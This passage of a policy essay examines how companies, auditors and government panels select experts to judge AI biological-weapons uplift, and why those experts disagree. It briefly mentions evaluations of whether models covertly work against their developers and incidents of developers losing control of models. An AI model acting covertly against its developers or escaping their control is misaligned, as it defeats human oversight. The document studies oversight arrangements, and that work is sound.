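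She may also want Anthropic to accept her into its access programme for life scientists, which would give her a reason not to offend the company. Biosecurity institutes have the opposite incentive, since they can raise money more easily when the threat seems grave. A company can't assume that these interests cancel out, because nobody knows how strong each one is. It could at least put the same question separately to virologists who use AI models in their research and to biosecurity specialists, and publish both sets of answers.

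### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is especially strong in biology, where a full account of what a model told a grader might be dangerous. But a reader who sees only that a passage is missing cannot tell which reason applied.

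The best-documented example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reviewed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and experts who haven't seen it cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

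Secrecy also hid some of Anthropic's own doubt from the public. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but a factor above two still seemed plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two.

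Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it also protects Anthropic from its competitors. Only people who have seen the evidence can judge how much of the redaction was necessary for safety.

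### Disclosing reviewers and dissent

The easiest remedy is to publish more about the reviewers. Companies could state each reviewer's field, pay and other ties to the company, and how many people declined to take part. They need not name every biologist, since some would not want the public to know that they work on weapons risks. They could also publish the spread of grades with the average, which would show whether virologists and AI evaluators had scored the same reports differently.

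Letting outside experts publish their disagreements is harder than publishing their names, but Anthropic has done it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed with part of Anthropic's ruling on its early-warning threshold, saying it was plausible that those models had already crossed it. METR published the review on 5 November, after Anthropic had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the disagreement became public too late to inform reactions to those releases.

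In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. For biological risk, readers could then see whether the people who doubted a ruling knew the most about the disputed question. This would do little to correct how companies select reviewers if every reviewer came from the same field.

### Third-party auditing

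*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that independent auditors use confidential evidence to check AI companies' safety claims, much as financial auditors check accounts. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, and could choose their own tests instead of approving the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

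Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can conclude little beyond the properties of one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for advanced AI in general and the second as an early goal for the leading companies. They say the top two are not yet feasible.

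Several of the proposed measures deal with how auditors are selected and paid. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. But the proposal leaves the basic problem of payment unsolved, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

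The proposal is also less specific about fields than about independence. Brundage and colleagues require expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, but an audit team could have all of it and still be unable to tell a workable biological plan from a bad one. They suggest that auditors who lack expertise should hire subcontractors or form consortia. This could bring in virologists and terrorism scholars, but only if someone noticed that the team needed them.

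People who evaluate AI models are well placed to design an auditing system, but they also stand to gain work and influence from it. Six of the paper's authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as assessors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have moved faster on embedded evaluators than on any other remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

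METR's new terms are much better than those of its earlier review, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic can now redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. How much more evidence METR can publish depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

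OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors get access to selected material for particular projects and not an employee's general access. The published terms vary considerably between evaluators:

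| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; limited redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
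| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Employees may also be unwilling to talk, which would make access to them of little use. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties.

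These arrangements provide a better check on claims about AI behaviour than on claims about biology. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (roughly, whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. None of its four assessors is primarily a biology organisation. Anthropic does use one, SecureBio, but gives it the least access and the least freedom to publish. METR's staff can find out whether Anthropic left an unfavourable grade out of a biological assessment, but they would need a virologist to tell them whether the grade was right. Anthropic could fill that gap by giving SecureBio the same terms as METR, or by letting METR add virologists and terrorism scholars to its team.

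## How governments and international bodies compose expert panels

Governments and international bodies usually publish their selection rules and their panel members' names, so outsiders can check which fields a panel covers. AI companies publish little about how they choose their own outside reviewers. The International AI Safety Report, the European Union's scientific panel and a United Nations panel all assess AI risks in general. The US National Academies, private institutions that advise the American government on science, instead assemble a new committee for each question.

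### Four ways to choose experts

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first edition. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final word on the text, while national governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers should come from a range of backgrounds, but the rules don't require any particular field. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025 but is missing from the new edition's list of nominating countries.

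The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission invited applications in 2025 and appointed 60 people the following June. Members need expertise in AI itself, so a virologist who had never worked on AI could not qualify. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, no country could have more than three members, and the under-represented gender had preference among equally qualified candidates.

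In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on the Secretary-General's recommendation. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

| Body | Who chooses | Fields required | Conflicts of interest | What its work can trigger |
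|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | None named | Contributors' interests should be transparent | Nothing directly; it makes no policy recommendations |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | AI | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations | Alerts that can lead to an investigation |
| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints | AI, its applications, or its policy and ethics | Members serve in a personal capacity | An annual report to governments |
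| National Academies committee | The Academies | Whatever the study needs | None, unless disclosed and unavoidable | Advice to the agency that asked for it |

The EU has the strictest rule on conflicts of interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the requirement that a member be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider. The European Commission (2025) also asked applicants for declarations covering close relatives. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, who could not sit on the EU panel. Excluding company staff deprives a panel of some knowledge, because these employees have worked with unreleased models that few outsiders have seen.

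The EU rule is harder to apply to people who test models for a living. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, joined the panel months before Apollo signed its agreement with OpenAI in November. The quoted wording does not make clear whether a contract with a member's employer counts as the member's own. A strict reading would exclude many of the people with the most experience testing advanced models.

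Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the UN panel should publish an itemised declaration of interests for each member. It compares the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual declarations in a searchable database, with the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where a committee reviews them in confidence. With itemised declarations, rather than a general assurance of independence, readers could match a member's interests to the passages that affect those interests.

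The bodies also treat disagreement differently. Advisers to the International AI Safety Report who still object to a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. National Academies committee members can attach a dissenting statement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its text as a broad consensus and adds that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this description who disagreed or about what. A paragraph on virology could have the support of 39 members who know little about the subject, even if the one member who knows it well thinks the paragraph is wrong.

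Only the EU panel can start a legal process. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Office can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. Leaving a field of expertise off this panel matters more than leaving it off the others, because members may not send an alert about a danger they are not trained to recognise.

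### How many members work on biology

According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, about 32 of the 40 members work mainly in AI, computing or data science. The other eight are a journalist, a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online, a specialist in AI governance, two physicists, a physician and an economist. This classification is partly a matter of judgement, since the physician and the economist now both run AI work. No biography mentions virology, biological weapons, terrorism or intelligence. Besides the physician, one member leads AI research in healthcare and another studies machine learning for cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics.

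The International AI Safety Report's advisers are mostly officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 names 31 advisers, and judging by their job titles, 19 work for governments, public agencies or intergovernmental organisations. No title includes biology, medicine or defence, but job titles don't always show relevant training. Canada's nominee, its chief science adviser Mona Nemer, is a biochemist.

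The report's 34 writers, including Bengio, are a better guide to who judged the evidence. At least two of them, Nicole Wheeler and Richard Moulange, specialise in biosecurity. So do at least two members of the EU panel, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. Nelson and Pannu are among the panel's 11 members from outside the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, so a panel restricted to that area would have excluded them.

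| Group | People | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report: writers | 34 | At least 2 |
| International AI Safety Report: advisers, July 2025 | 31 | None by job title |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | At least 2 |
| UN panel | 40 | None by biography |

Two specialists may be a reasonable share for a panel that must also consider fraud, hacking and loss of control. The Commission lists eight areas of expertise for its panel, two of which concern cybersecurity, while biology could come only under broader headings such as misuse. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about AI systems that improve themselves. Its membership suits those subjects much better than it would suit uplift.

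Citing the whole group's authority to support a conclusion about biology is a problem. Bengio and colleagues say that over 100 experts guided their report, but far fewer of them could check its section on biological and chemical risks. Outside experts who informally reviewed the 2026 edition, including Seth Donoughe of SecureBio and Luca Righetti, added some expertise. The published list does not match reviewers to chapters, so readers cannot tell how many biologists read the part on biology.

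The panels are not independent of one another. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Three more members of the EU panel worked on the 2026 report, one as a chapter lead, one as a writer and one as a senior adviser. By Goldman's measure, agreement among these three bodies deserves less weight than agreement among three separate groups.

### The American rule on balance

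The National Academies can choose a committee's members to suit a single question. They take suggestions from many sources but make the appointments themselves. In March 2025, one of their committees published a study of AI and biosecurity that a 2023 presidential order had told the Defense Department to commission.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise US federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent and the work they do. In 1997, Congress set separate rules for the National Academies, which must publish the names and short biographies of proposed committee members and let the public comment. A person with a relevant conflict of interest may serve only if the Academies disclose the conflict and judge it unavoidable. Membership must still be fairly balanced, but the Academies decide what balance the work requires, and their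 rules do not mention points of view.

An expert panel can balance opinions and still lack a field it needs. A committee on uplift might have five virologists who think AI models help novices a great deal and five who think they barely help, but nobody who could estimate how many people would attempt an attack. Adding terrorism scholars would fill that gap, even if they all agreed with one another.

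The law does not say how to tell whether a committee is balanced, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can decide. In 1989, a federal appeals court considered a complaint that a committee on microbes in food had no consumer representatives. The complaint failed because one of the three judges found the committee balanced enough and another thought the law gave courts no standard to apply. The third would have ruled for the consumer groups.

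Public comment may therefore do more for balance than the threat of a lawsuit. A terrorism scholar who reads the proposed list can point out that her field is missing while the Academies can still add someone. But the procedure is slow, and the biosecurity study's account of what AI tools could do was out of date within six months. Its committee had concluded that existing AI tools could not design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers in California reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes, though these did not flatly contradict the committee because they were variants of a known virus that infects only bacteria.

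### Experts who cannot speak in public

Some of the people who know most about biological attacks cannot explain their views to a public panel, because their evidence is secret. Governments can consult these experts through government testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both bodies test AI companies' models, sometimes before release. AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory and, on criminal misuse, with the Home Office. CAISI's predecessor set up a task force in 2024 that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

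These connections matter most when judging how many people would attempt an attack, a main source of uncertainty in Righetti's estimate. An intelligence agency that knows of unpublicised plots might narrow his range considerably, and it could publish the new range without describing any of the plots.

Outsiders would then have to take the range on trust, because they could not see how many cases it rested on. A terrorism scholar who thought it wrong would have nothing specific to dispute. Outsiders would also lose most of Goldman's sources of evidence about experts, including the experts' arguments and track records. An agency and its analysts may also share a mistaken assumption for years, because nobody outside can correct it.

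Withholding research can also reveal its importance, as happened with nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard tried from 1939 to keep findings on nuclear fission out of journals. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that weapons were possible and pressed their government to act. If testing bodies published results on every subject except one, an attacker could learn from the omission in the same way.

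After the war, American law made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. The rules strained relations with Britain but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs, with help from spies. Officials also used secrecy against critics. When investigators accused scientists of communist sympathies, the scientists' lawyers often could not see the relevant information. The essay accepts that there were good reasons to protect some nuclear secrets and objects mainly to how far the system spread.

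Testing bodies could reduce these drawbacks by giving a few outside scientists security clearance to review the evidence, and by publishing the reviewers' fields and whether they agreed. The public would then have more than the agency's own word to rely on. This would not help a foreign government, which is unlikely to accept another country's secret evidence about its own citizens.

### How entry rules shape a panel

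*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November, and 214 people completed all three.

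Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, AI safety organisations, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, as well as university posts focused on AI governance or risk. Publications could include policy documents and widely read preprints. Participants then declared which of the 24 risks they had expertise in and, for most questions, rated only those.

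On weapons questions, these rules admit a policy analyst who has spent two years at a think tank and considers weapons part of her expertise, but exclude a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory who has never worked on AI. They also exclude a former weapons inspector, a police officer who has investigated poison plots and a historian of state weapons programmes, unless they have moved into AI work. The only biosecurity specialists who qualify are those who already study AI.

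MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the participants as corporate specialists in AI risk, staff of the Korean and British AI institutes, university researchers and government policymakers. The description doesn't identify any of them as weapons specialists, though some of the researchers may have been. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Participants' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, if organisations and governments took no further measures. The category covers malware and autonomous weapons as well as biological ones. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. The interval reflects differences among the people who answered and does not indicate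 what another expert community would have said.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts gave annual risks of a human-caused epidemic that come to about 1.5% over five years, or 7% if a model matched a top team of virologists. These figures are not directly comparable with the 21%, which is an average and covers many more events. But an official who quoted 21% as the risk of a biological attack would be using a number that nobody in either study gave for that risk.

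Recruitment may have shaped the panel as much as the entry rules did. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants, about 40% of the panel, apparently came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they study.

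One result is weak evidence against the second concern. When all participants chose their three greatest worries, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but the severity score from those who claimed expertise in it placed it only twentieth. Specialists in this risk do not seem to have exaggerated it, although worry and severity are different measures, so the gap may have another cause.

The study also drew on the same community as the official panels. Many of its co-authors took part as experts, and the co-authors include the chair and vice-chair of the EU panel and six of the 34 writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Its agreement with those bodies therefore only weakly confirms their views. The data are public, so other researchers could check how much the ratings varied with participants' backgrounds, as Doran and Zimmerman did with earth scientists, but the data don't include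 the opinions of people excluded by the entry rules.

### Should AI researchers lead?

Rishi Bommasani (2025), an AI policy researcher at Stanford, proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that one community, the NeurIPS conference, take the leading role. NeurIPS is the best-known AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Writing before the UN panel existed, he thought that the International AI Safety Report summarised evidence well but that nobody had taken on the work of forming a consensus. He thinks NeurIPS could do this because AI scientists already attend it and policymakers respect it.

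He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to settle disputes, and hold debates with surveys before and after. It might first address which tests of AI models deserve trust and how to decide which models a law should cover.

Bommasani answers two objections, that policy is not NeurIPS's job and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that peer review already forms consensus on what counts as knowledge, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC found common ground. He acknowledges that AI companies' money and staff are prominent at the conference, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

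Another objection is that AI researchers would end up speaking for other fields. In one of his own examples, Bommasani says that work on consensus might reveal that no biosecurity test has general support, which would be useful to know. AI researchers can judge whether such a test gives stable scores and whether a model has seen the questions before. But they are not trained to judge whether a high score means that someone could do the laboratory work, so a NeurIPS statement that a test was valid would be what Ballantyne calls trespassing. The conference's prestige would make the error harder for policymakers to notice.

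Bommasani calls NeurIPS multidisciplinary, but he names only computer science, neuroscience, cognitive science and statistics. For the IPCC, which is his model, governments and organisations nominate authors from many disciplines, and separate working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how to limit it. Following that example for uplift would mean giving NeurIPS the questions about models and finding other bodies for the questions about laboratories and attackers. His proposal is persuasive for subjects such as measuring the computing power used in training, which AI researchers can settle largely on their own.

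An earlier case shows what can happen when one field drafts safety rules first. In February 1975, participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, almost all of them life scientists, drew up safety proposals for a new technique for combining DNA from different organisms. The proposals became the core of federal guidelines in June 1976, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did not adopt the guidelines as they stood. Its review board of scientists, physicians, officials and residents met in public twice a week that autumn. The city's rules of February 1977 went further than the federal ones, adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

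The new rules did not drive the research away, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The biologists were the right people to describe the hazards, and they gave the city specific early proposals to examine. But the biologists had less claim to decide what risk the neighbours should accept. A NeurIPS working group could play a similar role in AI policy if other fields and the public reviewed its conclusions before a government adopted them.

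### Who may audit

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide who may audit AI companies. California's AB 1405, a bill the state Assembly passed in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit required by state law, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

A register shows who the auditors are and makes it easier to hold them to account, but enrolment alone would not show which subjects a firm is competent to judge. A state could instead approve auditors subject by subject, much as medical regulators list doctors by specialism. An audit firm that wanted to judge claims about biological uplift would then need virologists, and the state would need virologists of its own to decide whether the firm had chosen well.

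## Finding out why communities disagree

A panel can include every relevant field and still disagree. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users had hidden which countries they were in. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, three of the five cases involved viruses and two involved toxins, and Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending to make weapons.

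Experts drew very different conclusions from Anthropic's report. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, told *Science* that many or all of the experiments were basic biology. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, had seen only examples that scientists could have managed without AI, although he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Wain-Hobson observes in *Anthropic Park 2* that people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down.

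Andersen was judging whether the experiments were unusual, Koblentz whether a weapons programme was behind them, and Eloit whether AI had made a difference. All three could therefore be right, even though this looks like two communities disagreeing over one claim.

### Five sources of disagreement

Experts who disagree about an AI safety claim may be answering different questions, relying on different evidence, applying different standards of proof, making different forecasts of AI progress, or holding different values. An official who mistakes one cause for another can waste time and money. More laboratory trials, for example, will not reconcile people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

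| Source of disagreement | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Each side writes down the AI model, user, harm and date it has in mind, then answers the other side's version | The answers to each version agree |
| Different evidence | Both sides study the same file and answer again | The estimates move together |
| Different standards of proof | Each side gives a probability as well as a verdict | The probabilities agree but the verdicts differ |
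| Different forecasts of AI progress | Each side answers for a named existing model, then for 2030 | They agree about the existing model only |
| Different values | Both sides assume the same probabilities and recommend a policy | The recommendations still differ |

The first test should be whether the communities are answering different questions, because the other tests mean little if they are. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts from the early years of ChatGPT, one expert thought language models posed no threat at all. The same expert had changed priorities because of AI tools for biological design, so a journalist could quote them on either side of the debate.

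Secrecy can prevent communities that disagree from studying the same evidence. The International AI Safety Report that the UK government published in January 2025 says that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face is confidential, so a virologist would need a security clearance to discuss it with an intelligence analyst.

People with different standards of proof may agree on how likely a risk is without realising it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an early review, concluded that the public language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, and called for studies linking access to information with real harm. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains, they could no longer rule out their models helping novices develop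 biological weapons. The models had improved by then, but "not shown" and "not ruled out" can also describe the same state of knowledge. Someone who saw a 15% chance that a model meaningfully increased the risk could truthfully say either.

Another of the anonymous experts had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a potential bioterrorist, and thought AI was in the same cycle of hype. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* argues against focusing on today's abilities, because defences take years to build and AI will have improved by the time they are ready. The expert and Noahpinion could agree completely about existing models.

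People who accept the same facts can still want different policies because their values differ, and no experiment can show that either side is mistaken. Suppose a restriction on AI help with virology costs $100 million a year in delayed research, and an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. On those figures alone, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of an epidemic by more than 0.01 percentage points ($100 million divided by $1 trillion). A virologist who gives extra weight to patients now waiting for treatments will demand a larger reduction, while an official who gives extra weight to the worst catastrophes will accept a smaller one.

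Disagreements often have several causes, and the tests can show roughly how much each contributes. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an attack at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, a difference of a factor of 100. If agreeing on exactly what counts as an attack reduces that to a factor of 10, the different definitions accounted for half the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten counts the same.

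### The dispute over tacit knowledge

One of the oldest disagreements about uplift is whether people can learn laboratory skills from text. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that they mostly cannot. She compared several state weapons programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and found that expertise belonged to teams who had learned by working together. Money, equipment and written procedures did not replace it. Soviet managers who set up an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had procedures from an existing plant, but still needed years of work and help from experienced staff. Secrecy made learning harder by separating scientists who needed to learn from one another. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known casualties.

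Kathleen Vogel came to a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). One of her cases began in 2002, when researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus using its published genetic sequence. Many commentators concluded that anyone with the sequence could do the same. Vogel interviewed scientists and found that the work depended on a preparation that was unreliable even for experienced researchers, and on skills the laboratory had developed over many years.

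These histories are good evidence that written procedures were not enough, but weaker evidence about AI models, which can answer questions from someone whose experiment has just failed.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and argue that text can convey how to do this work. From these cases they derive "elements of success" that a language model can put into words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recreating live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models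 can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

Both sides use poliovirus as a test case. Vogel studied what people had to do to make it, while Brent and McKelvey studied whether a model could describe the work correctly. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is a set of conversations, which does not show how often someone following the advice would succeed. The Norwegian case has a similar weakness, since one success does not show how many people tried and failed. Making explosives, unlike making poliovirus, also does not require keeping living cells healthy.

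Part of the dispute disappears once the two sides define their terms. Brent and McKelvey describe tacit knowledge as hands-on skill "that cannot be easily verbalized". *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions on dangerous knowledge, treats some troubleshooting knowledge as tacit even though written questions can test it. Harvard's Belfer Center says language models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

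In 2010 Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group and sharing its habits of judgement. A model trained on a vast amount of scientific writing may supply much of the relational kind, but it cannot give anyone the somatic kind. The historians' cases seldom separate relational from somatic knowledge, because experienced staff who moved to a new plant brought both.

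Both sides can consider the same evidence from Active Site's laboratory trial. Its main result fits the historians' view, since AI models did not help more novices finish. But when Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed the trial, they traced many failures in one task to wrong choices that correct advice could have prevented. Most participants who chose correctly still failed, so missing information was probably not the only obstacle.

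The trial also counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim about older models. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial used models from 2025, which were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey thought good enough to guide a user. Brent is a molecular biologist, so he may have got better answers because he knew what to ask.

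Different standards of proof explain some of the remaining disagreement. Brent and McKelvey treat accurate guidance as enough to call the danger real. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the same Hindustan Times article that having a virus's genetic material is a long way from having a deadly agent. The two sides also fear different mistakes. Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed assessments create a false sense of security, whereas Vogel worried that governments would base policy on an exaggerated threat.

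Forecasts matter less to this dispute than to questions about future models, because Brent and McKelvey's claim is about models that already existed. Better models could soon remove most of the relational barrier, but the somatic barrier would remain until machines or hired workers could do the bench work. Definitions and evidence seem to account for most of the dispute, and more research could settle much of it.

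### The RAND paper and the National Academies report

The RAND paper and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the biosecurity study that the Defense Department commissioned, cover different AI systems and different tasks. Readers could easily mistake the RAND paper for a rebuttal because the two came out nine months apart and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

| | Brent and McKelvey | National Academies |
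|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can a general language model guide someone through making a known virus? | How could AI tools for biology increase or reduce the risk of an epidemic? |
| AI systems | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 | Biological design tools, and the data used to train them |
| Method | Case studies and conversations with the models | Review by an expert committee |
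| Conclusion | Models can already guide a motivated user | Existing tools could not design a new virus from scratch |
| Recommendation | Better tests of models, and probably broader measures | Monitor progress and respond to specific advances |

A language model that could teach someone to make a known virus might be unable to design a new one. A design tool might produce a new genetic sequence without giving its user any laboratory instructions. Both conclusions could therefore have been true when published.

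The National Academies committee was reassured mainly by a technical finding. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* says that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, and the committee based its recommendations on that finding. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the committee preferred responses tied to particular developments over blanket restrictions on research. A committee member wrote for The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology is "neither so dire nor so utopian".

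Newer AI systems are making the distinction between the two reports less clear. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on language models. The agents managed the first steps of selecting and operating design tools, which could let people with less training use these tools. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that agents could design a weapon, and called for tests of that ability.

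Laboratory skill also matters for design tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone still has to make an AI-generated design and test whether it works. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) likewise reports that Stanford researchers' AI-designed viruses, which infect only bacteria, took a great deal of manual work to produce.

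### What five experts said in 2026

The positions of five prominent experts on AI-enabled weapons are easier to reconcile than news coverage in 2026 suggested, because each expert was mainly answering a different question. Journalists often presented biologists as divided between those who feared such weapons and those who did not.

| Expert | Background | Position | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
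| David Relman, Stanford | Microbiology, biosecurity | A chatbot he tested described an attack in detail, including points he had not asked about | What will a model tell a user? |
| Kevin Esvelt, MIT | Evolutionary engineering | Many AI designs for viruses will fail, but an attacker with enough of them may need only one to work | What could future design tools make possible? |
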